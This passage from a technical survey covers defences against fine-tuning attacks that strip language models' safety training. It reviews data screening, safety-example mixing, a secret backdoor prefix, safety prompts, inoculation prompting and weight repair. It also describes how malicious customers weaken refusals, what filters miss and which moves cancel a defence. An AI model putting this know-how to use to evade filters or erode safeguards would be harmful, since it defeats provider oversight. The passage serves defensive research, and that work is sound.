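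"Grey-box" is used even less consistently. Li and colleagues use it for access to token probabilities, and *AI Forensics* uses it for access to a deployed system's logs and prompts without the model's weights. In *Expanding External Access*, it includes access to some internal activations and permission to fine-tune the model. A defender cannot tell from the label alone whether a method is usable, so it is safer to check what the method takes as input.

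### Hardening the model in advance

Without access to customers' jobs, the developer can also give the starting model extra safety training designed to make its refusals harder to remove. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, the developer does this partly by simulating harmful updates and training the model to respond to them less. Each step of this training takes about as much compute as four ordinary steps, but the developer does this training only once, however many customers fine-tune the model, and their jobs run exactly as before.

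Only the developer can harden a closed model such as GPT-4.1, because hardening changes the weights and nobody else can change them before customers start fine-tuning. A cloud host could harden its own copy of an open-weight model, taking over part of the developer's job. Business customers and auditors can only ask for a hardened model or choose one where it exists. Hardening a starting model also does not protect the versions that customers have already fine-tuned from it.

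Some defences combine hardening the weights with changes to the later training run. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) studies models with public weights, so it considers only the parts of such defences that a developer can apply before release. A developer whose model runs on someone else's cloud likewise cannot count on the host to make the changes to training. The hardened weights then have to withstand whatever training the customer chooses, and on a service like Tinker the customer also writes the loss function.

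## Screening the training data before the job starts

A host that is allowed to read uploads can screen them for harmful data before training. It gives each record zᵢ a score s(zᵢ) that estimates how harmful it is, chooses a threshold τ, and flags every record with s(zᵢ) > τ. It can then drop the flagged records and train on the rest, or reject the whole file.

Whether a host drops flagged records or rejects the whole file makes a large difference to honest customers. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless record in 200, and a customer uploads 1,000 harmless records. Dropping would remove about five records, which the customer would hardly notice. Rejecting every file with a flagged record would turn away 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent, of such customers, if the errors are independent. The host can avoid this by rejecting a file only when the number of flagged records passes a second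 threshold. But then a few harmful records can get through, and Qi and colleagues seriously damaged GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft check

OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, an announcement from August 2023, describes screening training data with the Moderation API, a classifier that any developer can use, and a moderation system powered by GPT-4. OpenAI's current guide to supervised fine-tuning explains how the company tests the finished model, but not how it screens text. Customers whose files fail get a message saying that the file contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or is meant to produce outputs that violate them. The words "too many" suggest a threshold on the number or share of flagged records.

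According to *Vision fine-tuning*, OpenAI leaves out any image that contains people, faces, children or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) and trains on the rest.

Microsoft screens training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Its classifiers grade each as safe, low, medium or high, according to Microsoft's *content filter severity levels*. If the check finds content above a set threshold, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories were flagged and doesn't charge for the job. None of the four categories obviously covers fraud or malware, so a dataset that taught a model to help with either might pass. Customers cannot change the threshold, even if Microsoft has allowed them to loosen the filters on their deployed models.

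That rule caused trouble for a customer building a classifier. In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) wrote that the check had flagged 70 items for violence. The classifier needed those examples, so deleting them would not have helped.

Customers have posted similar complaints on OpenAI's developer forum. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, OpenAI would not accept a file with some crude language from an academic who wanted a model to classify political discourse. Another customer in that thread got a file through only by cutting it from 120 lines to 15. The customer who started *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* had used the same data in earlier jobs without problems. In *Fine-tuning blocked* and *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, customers ran their files through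 the public moderation tool, which flagged little or nothing, but OpenAI still rejected them.

Nobody can work out a false positive rate from these anecdotal threads, because outsiders cannot inspect the files and people whose files pass have no reason to post. If OpenAI still uses a second system, as it did in 2023, that would explain the mismatch with the public moderation tool, since a file can pass one check and fail the other.

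Hosts also have to decide how much to tell a customer whose file they reject. A precise error message helps an honest customer fix the file, but it also helps an attacker learn what the filter misses. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI wrote that the company had at first kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse.

### Scores based on the text

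The simplest way to score a training record is with a moderation classifier, which gives it a number for each category of harm. The largest number can serve as the record's score. OpenAI's classifier is free within rate limits, according to the company's *omni moderation information for developers*, so a business customer can check its own data before uploading it.

In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's classifier and Meta's Llama Guard with their own gradient-based filter. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise dialogues, using two datasets that each had 1,000 ordinary records and 100 harmful ones. The harmful records were openly harmful in one dataset, while those in the other contained no obviously harmful text but still weakened refusals when used for training.

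| Filter | Harmful response rate, openly harmful records | Harmful response rate, harmless-looking records |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 0% |
| No filter | 98% | 75% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 75% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% |

None of the filters reduced the customer's gains from fine-tuning by much. The score for summary quality rose from 0.34 before fine-tuning to between 0.51 and 0.54 in every case. Safety depended heavily on the choice of classifier, but neither classifier did well on both datasets. The order of the two classifiers in the right-hand column is uncertain because its figures are averages of five runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points for Llama Guard.

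A safety classifier can separate many openly harmful records from harmless ones, although *Surgery* (2026), a defence that changes the training run, assumes that nobody can. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated a malicious customer and removed the records that a safety classifier flagged. The fine-tuned model's safety score rose from 3.27 to 79.23, and its score on a test of general knowledge did not fall. Their own method, which changes the loss token by token, reached 89.42, so filtering gave about 88 per cent of that improvement without changing the training run. Filtering did worse when a single record mixed safe and harmful text, because the classifier could label the whole record safe.

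A general language model can also act as the judge, though a weak one does the job badly. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, asked a model whether each record was harmful to use for fine-tuning. In a dataset where a quarter of the records were harmful, Llama-2-7B had a harmful response rate of 40.6 per cent when the flagged records were removed, compared with 39.9 per cent without filtering. In the Vicuna-7B experiments, filtering with the same question removed most of the dataset.

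### Scores based on a model's internals

A classifier's score depends on what a record contains, but the host wants to know what training on the record will do to the model. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, estimate this from gradients. The gradient g(z) of the loss on a record z determines how a training step on z changes the weights. For one small step with learning rate η, the loss on some other example z′ falls by approximately

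η ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. If z′ is a harmful request with a reply that complies, a large value means that training on z would make that reply more likely.

He and colleagues average the gradients of ten such harmful examples to get g_harm. They then pair the same requests with safe replies and average those gradients to get g_safe. Each record's score is

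s(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

The method scales the gradients to the same magnitude, because otherwise the score favours short records. It uses only the first ten tokens of each reply, which usually show whether the model is refusing.

Suppose a broadband company uploads three records and each gradient has only two entries, with the invented values g_harm = (0.9, 0.2) and g_safe = (0.1, 0.9). A real gradient has millions or billions of entries.

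| Record | g(z) | Similarity to harmful examples | Similarity to safe examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps for resetting a router | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Explanation of a late fee | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.70 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| Refusal to reveal another customer's address | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the host would drop the router instructions, although no human reader would object to them. If it used only similarity to harmful examples, it would drop the late-fee explanation too.

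To test the score, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 records at a time from Alpaca, after removing anything openly harmful. The highest-scoring records produced a harmful response rate of 66.5 per cent, random ones 13.0 per cent and the lowest-scoring ones 3.8 per cent. When the score left out the safe examples, the ranking was useless, since the lowest-scoring records did slightly more damage than the highest. The full score was less reliable on Dolly, where the highest-scoring records produced a rate of 53.3 per cent, but the lowest-scoring ones produced 17.5 per cent, more than the 8.2 per cent from random records.

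Choi and colleagues use the model's internal representations and need no reference set of harmful examples. They take a vector xᵢ for each record, subtract the dataset's average, and find the k directions v₁, …, vₖ along which the records vary most. The score is

sᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ ⟨xᵢ, vⱼ⟩²

The method works if harmful records differ from the rest more than the harmless ones differ from each other. It might fail on a dataset in several languages, because language could account for most of the variation. It also needs about 100 labelled records to set k and the threshold. On the dataset where a quarter of the records were harmful, it cut Llama-2's harmful response rate from 39.9 to 28.8 per cent, while deleting the same number of records at random cut it only to 37.9 per cent.

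GradShield, the most effective filter in Hu and colleagues' comparison, also uses gradients. It scores each record by how far a training step on it would shift the start of the model's reply to a harmful prompt from "I", as in "I can't help", towards "Sure". The host first trains on the whole file and tests the resulting model. If the model passes, the host releases it without computing the scores, so most honest customers' jobs need almost no extra computation. If it fails, the host scores the records, removes those above a threshold chosen from the distribution of the scores, and trains again on the rest.

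Hu and colleagues estimate that scoring takes about as much compute as one epoch of training, or 25 per cent of a four-epoch job. Their estimate leaves out the second training run, which brings the total for a contaminated job to more than twice the original compute. When half the records were harmful, one round of filtering left a harmful response rate of 26 per cent, and a second round reduced it to 1 per cent. When 90 per cent of the records were harmful, the rate was still 25 per cent after two rounds.

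GradShield filters the training data only after a model fails a safety test, so it does nothing about a harmful model that passes. Hu and colleagues therefore exclude hidden triggers and encoded data from the attacks they consider.

A filter designed to find a suspicious group of records may flag one even in a clean file. *GradSentry* (2026), which looks for records that plant hidden triggers, reports this risk for methods that sort records into clusters. Filtering with its own gradient-based score kept most of the records in datasets that contained nothing harmful.

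None of these filters needs control of the optimiser. Text classifiers need only the data. Scores based on representations or gradients also need access to a model's internals, which a business customer of GPT-4.1 does not have. An open model might substitute for GPT-4.1. The records that He and colleagues selected with Llama-2-7B also weakened the safety of Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. But those are all fairly small open models, so this is weak evidence about a large closed one.

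### Why harmless-looking records still weaken refusals

A perfect filter for harmful content would not make fine-tuning safe. Choi and colleagues tested this by training a model only on the records labelled harmless in a dataset where 30 per cent were harmful. The model still gave harmful replies to 32.0 per cent of the test prompts, slightly more than a model trained on data screened by their own imperfect filter.

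*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the model becoming more compliant. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones is nearly at right angles to the direction that separates complying from refusing. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved the model's response to harmful requests much further along the compliance direction than along the harmfulness direction. This fits the evidence from Cao and colleagues that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests. Almost every record in an ordinary dataset shows an assistant doing what the user asked, so almost every record can push the model a little further towards compliance.

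DataShield scores each record by how much more compliant the customer's reply is than the reply the starting model would have given:

s(x) = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

Here v is the compliance direction, h(y′) is the average activation over the customer's reply y′, and h(y) is the same for the model's own reply y. To save computing time, the filter estimates h(y) from the last token of the prompt.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues took 10,000 records each from Alpaca and Dolly, dropped the 20 per cent that each filter scored as riskiest, and fine-tuned on the rest. These are the harmful response rates for Llama-3.1-8B on one of their three sets of test prompts:

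| Filter | What it uses | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| No filter | – | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| GradSafe | Gradients, compared with those of unsafe prompts | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| He and colleagues' score | Gradients, compared with harmful and safe examples | 52.0% | 71.5% |
| SEAL | A separately trained ranking model | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| LARF | Representations in layers that affect refusal | 39.5% | 50.3% |
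| DataShield | Movement along the compliance direction | 32.5% | 47.0% |

The best filter removed a little under half of the harm but left the model three to four times as harmful as before. It also deleted 2,000 records from a customer who had done nothing wrong. The Llama-3.1 results are safer to rely on than the paper's Dolly results for two other models, which contain identical rows of figures that suggest a copying error.

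Guo and colleagues' ranking of records by conflict with safety made little difference to the damage, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' ranking made a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful response rate of 47.0 per cent after training on the 1,000 Alpaca records they scored as riskiest, and under 1 per cent after training on the 1,000 they scored as safest. This may be because movement towards compliance predicts the damage better than conflict with safety does.

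Customers cannot easily spot the risky records themselves. The riskiest records in the study by He and colleagues were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics, while Zhang, Zhou and colleagues blame open-ended questions with long answers. But school mathematics mostly did little harm in the newer models that Cao and colleagues tested.

### Reading the dataset as a whole

Egler and colleagues explain that a filter that checks records one at a time will pass a dataset whose records are harmful only in combination. Their auditing agent can therefore compare many records, and it has a tool that covers every record by summarising the dataset in chunks.

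When the agent could only view the records, it detected 23.1 per cent of malicious jobs at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and 43.1 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent. Basic content moderation would have caught none of them. The false positive rates come from 100 audits of five harmless models, so 1 per cent is one audit.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach to predict what a dataset will do to a model. An agent searches a dataset of 1,000 records, typically reads 100 to 200 of them, and writes a short report on patterns that might corrupt the model. A second step scores how strongly and how broadly the data pushes towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then predicts the outcome from those scores, how often each problem usually appears, and how the target model behaved before training. The problems include deception and sycophancy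 (telling users what they want to hear), so the forecasts cover more than lost refusals.

When comparing a case where a problem appeared after training with one where it did not, the forecaster ranked the first as riskier 80 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Leading language models scored between 48 and 65 per cent when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a forecast. The forecaster does not need the target model's weights, so it also works for closed models such as GPT-4.1.

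Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to help a classifier choose records to delete from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, after all the records had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. On multiple-choice tests, this produced the smallest increase in bad behaviour for all four models, with one tie, although the comparison with deleting the same number of records at random was mixed. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the increase was 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without, and the error bars overlapped. The method may find some records that OpenAI's filter misses, but it has not clearly made models behave better in conversation. Chen and colleagues leave larger and deliberately obfuscated datasets for future work.

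## Adding safety examples and changing prompts

A business customer with no access to the weights or the training procedure still writes the training file and the system message its product sends with each request. Four methods need only these, so they work through ordinary supervised fine-tuning interfaces. The simplest adds refusals to the training file. The other three rely on how training depends on the prompt. Training raises p(a | s, u), the probability of reply a given system message s and user message u, and the effect is often weaker under a different system message. A defender can therefore train a behaviour under one system message and deploy the model under another.

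### Mixing refusals into the training data

The customer's own dataset D may give the model no reason to keep refusing. The defender can supply one by adding a safety set S, in which each example pairs a harmful request with a safe reply. The loss becomes

L(Δθ) = − Σ_{i∈D} log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ) − Σ_{j∈S} log p(aⱼ | sⱼ, uⱼ; θ + Δθ)

With N customer examples and M safety examples, the safety share is ρ = M / (N + M), and the average loss per example is

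(1 − ρ) L̄_D + ρ L̄_S

where L̄_D and L̄_S are the average losses on the two sets. A safety-trained model already gives refusals a high probability, so L̄_S starts small. It grows if the customer's data pushes the model towards compliance, and its gradient then pushes back with a strength proportional to ρ. If ρ is too low, the customer's data wins. If it is too high, the model starts refusing harmless requests that resemble the safety examples.

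The loss is summed over tokens, so short refusals carry less weight than their share of the examples suggests. Fifty refusals of 40 tokens each, mixed with 1,000 replies of 160 tokens each, make up 4.8 per cent of the examples but only 1.2 per cent of the tokens.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the mixture, and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or 2.4 to 4.8 per cent. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by less than one point.

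The safety examples also made the model too cautious with harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. With 2,000 safety examples, it gave overcautious replies to more than half of the 50 prompts of this kind. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few such prompts. Safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I…?") gave less protection against harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") than examples phrased as instructions.

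These experiments show that a few refusals can teach safety to models with no safety training, but they didn't test whether refusals can preserve safety training a model already has. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) by fine-tuning the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics, with and without 2,483 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. Safety examples seem to protect best against requests that resemble them. On 400 direct harmful requests, adding the examples cut the harmful response rate from 11.0 to 0.3 per cent. On 100 requests that began like a maths problem and ended by asking for something harmful, the rate fell only from 22 to 14 per cent, compared with 4 per cent before any fine-tuning.

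A file with harmful records needs many more example refusals. In the 2024 NeurIPS paper *BackdoorAlign*, Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful. The share of harmful replies was 94.9 per cent with no example refusals in the file, 34.9 per cent with 11, 33.1 per cent with 100, 9.8 per cent with 200 and 4.7 per cent with 300. Matching the original model's 3.3 per cent would therefore have taken at least three example refusals for every harmful record.

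### A secret prefix for the safety examples

Wang and colleagues reached 3.6 per cent with only 11 safety examples. Their method, Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment, uses a backdoor for defence. The provider plants a hidden cue that triggers refusals.

The provider generates a secret string c of 150 random tokens and puts it before the system message in each safety example. It adds these examples to the customer's file, leaves the customer's own records alone, and trains as usual. The second sum in the loss becomes

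− Σ_{j∈S} log p(aⱼ | c‖sⱼ, uⱼ; θ + Δθ)

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. Once the model is in service, the provider puts c before the system message of every request, harmful or not. Harmful records in the customer's data may even strengthen the association, because they show the model complying only when c is absent.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful response rate | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful response rate |
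|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 100 harmful examples | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| The same, with 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| The same, with 11 prefixed safety examples | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The prefix has to be present in both training and use. When Wang and colleagues left it out of the requests, Llama 2's rate rose from 3.6 to 26.2 per cent. Adding it to requests for a model trained on ordinary safety examples made almost no difference. Llama 2's standard safety prompt worked nearly as well as a random prefix, with a rate of 7.6 per cent. The stronger argument for random tokens is that a customer cannot guess them and train against them.

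The 3.6 per cent rate may make the method look more effective than it is, because the 11 safety examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions, one from each category of harm. The rate was 20.7 per cent when a language model generated the safety examples.

Wang and colleagues argue that the prefix should not cause refusals of harmless requests, because the starting model has never learned to refuse them and 11 examples are too few to teach it to. The prefix did not noticeably lower scores on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks are a weak test of whether the model is overcautious with harmless questions that sound dangerous.

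### Training without a safety prompt and deploying with one

Many system messages contain a safety prompt, which is a set of instructions to refuse harmful requests. Developers commonly use the same prompt in training and deployment, because a mismatch can hurt performance on the task. Lyu and colleagues instead recommend "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", in which the customer leaves the safety prompt out of the training file and adds it when deploying the model.

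They tried every combination on school mathematics, using the safety prompt that Meta recommended for Llama 2. The harmful response rates are for the 400 direct requests.

| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Llama-2: maths accuracy | Llama-2: harmful response rate | GPT-3.5 Turbo: maths accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo: harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No | 20.3% | 2.8% | 71.1% | 27.3% |
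| No fine-tuning | Yes | 6.5% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 0.8% |
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% | 72.7% | 22.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% | 73.1% | 27.0% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% | 71.0% | 36.3% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% | 72.4% | 4.5% |

Fine-tuning with the safety prompt made the prompt much less effective. With the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from 0.8 per cent before fine-tuning to 27.0 per cent afterwards, about the same as the original model's rate without a safety prompt. Leaving the prompt out of training preserved most of its effect, but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on Llama-2 and by less than one point on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

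One plausible reason is that ordinary records teach compliance, so a model trained with the safety prompt before every record learns to comply when that prompt is present. Lyu and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of the effect. They found that a customer who has trained with one safety prompt cannot fix the problem by switching to another.

The rule also helped with the harmful requests that began like maths problems. Safety examples alone had left the rate at 14 per cent. The rule alone brought it down to 5 per cent, and using both brought it to 4 per cent.

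*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, a 2026 study by Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, compared using a safety prompt with choosing safer training data in three models that take speech as input (Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni). All the training data was harmless. Kimi-Audio's harmful response rate rose from 4.6 to 87.1 per cent after training on the quarter of a set of spoken questions closest in meaning to harmful prompts, but only to 5.4 per cent after training on a random quarter.

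Keeping only the recordings farthest from harmful prompts, by meaning or by sound, lowered Audio Flamingo 3's rate below its starting point in every test. The results for Kimi-Audio were mixed. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate still rose, from 0.2 per cent to between 1.7 and 10.8 per cent on the main set of test prompts. The selection also discarded between a quarter and three-quarters of the customer's data.

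The safety prompt was more reliable. Roh and colleagues took one badly affected version of each model and added three sentences to its prompt, telling it to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests. The three models' rates fell from 65.6, 24.4 and 30.1 per cent to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.6 per cent. On a second set of test prompts, they fell to between 0.4 and 5.9 per cent.

It is unclear how much the prompt reduces performance for honest users, because the study's test of general reasoning compared models before and after fine-tuning, not with and without the prompt. The reduction can be large. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the safety prompt cut the original Llama-2's maths accuracy from 20.3 to 6.5 per cent.

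### Inoculation prompting

A training file can also teach bad habits that have little to do with refusals. If a company's support agents flatter customers, a model trained on their replies will learn to flatter too. Inoculation prompting lets the company keep those replies in the training file. The company adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leaves the request out when the model is in use.

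*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Models trained with the system message "You always speak in Spanish" later answered new questions in English, but often still in capitals.

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 0.01 under its normal system message and 0.9 when told to speak Spanish. The loss from the choice of language is −log 0.01 = 4.6 without the instruction and −log 0.9 = 0.1 with it. The loss is lower with the instruction because the model is already likely to reply in Spanish, as the training data requires.

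Several results support this account. An instruction worked only if it described the trait, and similar wording without the trait had no effect. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching test with a character who writes in capitals worked less well. A separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions which drew out more of the trait before training usually suppressed it better afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases, and in the fifth the model did not follow the instructions in the first place.

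Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour on three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so the method would not stop a coding assistant trained on insecure code from writing it.

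Wichers and colleagues tested four other traits: code that passes only the visible tests, ratings based on a misleading clue, agreement with wrong answers, and abusive replies. Inoculation reduced all four without much loss of skill, and generally did better than a corrective instruction added only when the model was used. The training data in these experiments openly displayed the unwanted trait, so the results do not show that inoculation is a better way to preserve refusals. In their tests with harmful requests, inoculation slightly reduced compliance in two models and increased it in another. Its effectiveness can also depend on small differences in wording. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made one instruction much less effective.

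The main weakness of inoculation prompting is that the trait stays in the model and can return. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against emergent misalignment on five datasets. The model gave misaligned replies 1.2 per cent of the time with no system message and 48.1 per cent with the inoculation instruction restored. Harmless prompts can also bring the trait back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that telling an inoculated GPT-4.1 to be "maximally truth-seeking" was enough to produce misaligned replies.

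Diluting bad data with ordinary good data has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned replies to standard questions, but when the system message asked for answers formatted as Python code, 31.2 per cent of its replies were misaligned. The added data was ordinary conversation, not refusals, so this is only indirect evidence about safety examples. Still, a customer who uses either method should also test the model with prompts that resemble the training data.

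Choosing those prompts by their wording alone would miss some triggers. Kwon and colleagues found that how strongly a prompt brought back misalignment correlated better with the similarity of the model's internal activations to those in training (0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model) than with similarity of wording (0.67). A host could use this to pick test prompts, but a customer with text-only access could not. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible remedy, further training that teaches the inoculated model to reply normally even when the instruction returns.

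### The four methods on 1,000 support dialogues

Suppose a broadband company has 1,000 support dialogues and a system message describing the model as its support assistant. None of the dialogues is harmful, but in some the agent agrees with a customer who has misread a bill. The company could apply each method as follows.

| Method | Training file | System message in training | System message in use |
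|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in refusals | 1,000 dialogues and 50 refusals | The company's own | The company's own |
| Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment | 1,000 dialogues and 11 refusals | The company's own, with the secret prefix on the 11 refusals only | Secret prefix, then the company's own |
| Pure Tuning, Safe Testing | 1,000 dialogues | The company's own, with no safety prompt | Safety prompt, then the company's own |
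| Inoculation prompting | 1,000 dialogues | The company's own, plus "Agree with the customer about the bill, even if the customer is wrong" | The company's own |

Fifty refusals in 1,000 examples is the same proportion as the upper end of the range that worked for Bianchi and colleagues, who used 20,000 examples. The company should then ask the model some harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen process on a router. If the model refuses, the company can remove some refusals from the training data or add a few such questions with proper answers.

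Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries. The harmful response rate rose from 3.3 to 6.6 per cent. When the file also included 11 prefixed refusals, the rate was 0.7 per cent, and the summary quality score was 0.45 instead of 0.48.

Pure Tuning, Safe Testing is the easiest place to start, since it needs no new data and the company can drop the safety prompt later if it hurts the service. The company can also easily combine it with the 50 refusals. Inoculation addresses a different problem, the agents' habit of giving in, and the company could add the instruction only to the dialogues that show this habit. Tan and colleagues did something similar with a file that was half Spanish and half French. They gave only the Spanish half an instruction to answer in Spanish, and the model learned to answer in French.

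A host's data screening might reject some of these files, because safety examples contain harmful requests and inoculation instructions can sound malicious. But OpenAI's service accepted both kinds of file from the researchers.

### Who has to apply them

An honest company can use all four methods itself, because it controls both the file and the system message, but a malicious customer won't, so the host has to act. Adding refusals to a file does not require reading the customer's records, so some hosts that have promised not to inspect data can still use this defence.

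A host that adds ordinary refusals has to guess how many it needs, since the number depends on how much harmful data the customer has uploaded. A small fixed number of refusals works better when they carry the secret prefix. When Wang and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to the 1,000 dialogue summaries, the harmful response rate was 72.0 per cent with no defence, 22.6 per cent with 11 ordinary refusals and 10.6 per cent with 11 prefixed ones. The prefix also cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 48.7 to 4.7 per cent in a test where the file had no harmful content but gave the model a new, fully obedient identity. Neither test involved harmful data hidden in a code.

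A host could also add a standard safety prompt to every request. But a malicious customer who knew the wording could include it in the training file, and Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that this would largely cancel its effect. The host would have to keep the prompt secret or remove it from uploaded files. A customer who downloads the trained weights and runs them elsewhere can leave out both the prefix and the safety prompt.

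Inoculation has one possible use against malicious customers. Tan and colleagues trained a model on code examples with insecure answers wherever the prompt contained a hidden marker. They gave the examples a system message saying that the assistant was malicious only when the prompt contained "an unusual token". This greatly weakened the marker's effect after training, even though the message did not identify the marker or the poisoned records. A host could add such a message to a suspicious file, but the host would have to guess correctly that the file contained this kind of marker.

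## Repairing the model after training

A host, or a platform that serves uploaded adapters, can also repair the finished weights without using the customer's data or rerunning the job. A business customer cannot edit the weights, so its only option is to run a short corrective fine-tuning job through the provider's interface.

Repair looks feasible because fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests, so a small change to the weights might be enough to restore refusals.

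### Adding a safety direction back

The simplest repair is arithmetic on the weights. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, call their version RESTA, for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". They estimate a safety direction by subtracting the weights of an unaligned model, one that complies with harmful requests, from those of the safety-trained model:

δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

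They then add a multiple γ of this direction to the fine-tuned model:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γ δ_safe

The method assumes that the customer's job changed the weights in two ways. It made a useful change, δ_task, and it also moved the model some distance λ backwards along the safety direction. After the repair, the weights are

θ_aligned + δ_task − (λ − γ) δ_safe

so the repair is exact when γ equals λ. The host does not know λ. If the job moved the model back by 0.8 and the host adds 0.5, some of the damage remains. If the job moved it back by only 0.2, the host overshoots. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for every model.

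The unaligned model could be the raw language model from before assistant training, but the difference between it and the safety-trained model would then include helpfulness as well as safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead made an unaligned version of the safety-trained model by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. A host needs to make this version only once for each starting model and type of training, and can use the same safety direction for every customer.

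The tests of RESTA used versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on harmless data in five areas: instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, code, and mathematics. The starting model's harmful response rate was 2.2 per cent. When the customer's job had trained adapters, the repair cut the average rate from 33.6 to 13.2 per cent. When the job had trained all the weights, the repair cut it from 22.2 to 4.7 per cent. Randomly deleting 30 per cent of the customer's weight changes before the repair, and scaling up the rest to compensate, lowered the repaired rates slightly, to 12.2 and 4.3 per cent.

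The repair lowered average scores on the customers' tasks by less than one point. The 100 questions used to create the unaligned twin came from the same benchmark as the test questions, which could make the repair look more effective than it is. But on a separate benchmark with different topics, the repair also cut the average rate for adapters from 18.2 to 5.9 per cent.

### Projecting the customer's update

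Safe LoRA, which Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, developed for adapters, removes part of the customer's update instead of adding a correction. It works on one layer at a time. The first step is again a subtraction:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

For the unaligned weights, the method uses the raw pretrained model, which many developers of open-weight models publish alongside the chat version. It therefore needs no data and no training. From V it builds a matrix that projects any update ΔW onto the subspace that V defines:

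Ĉ = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ

The method then measures how closely the update agrees with its own projection:

similarity = ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ĈΔW‖)

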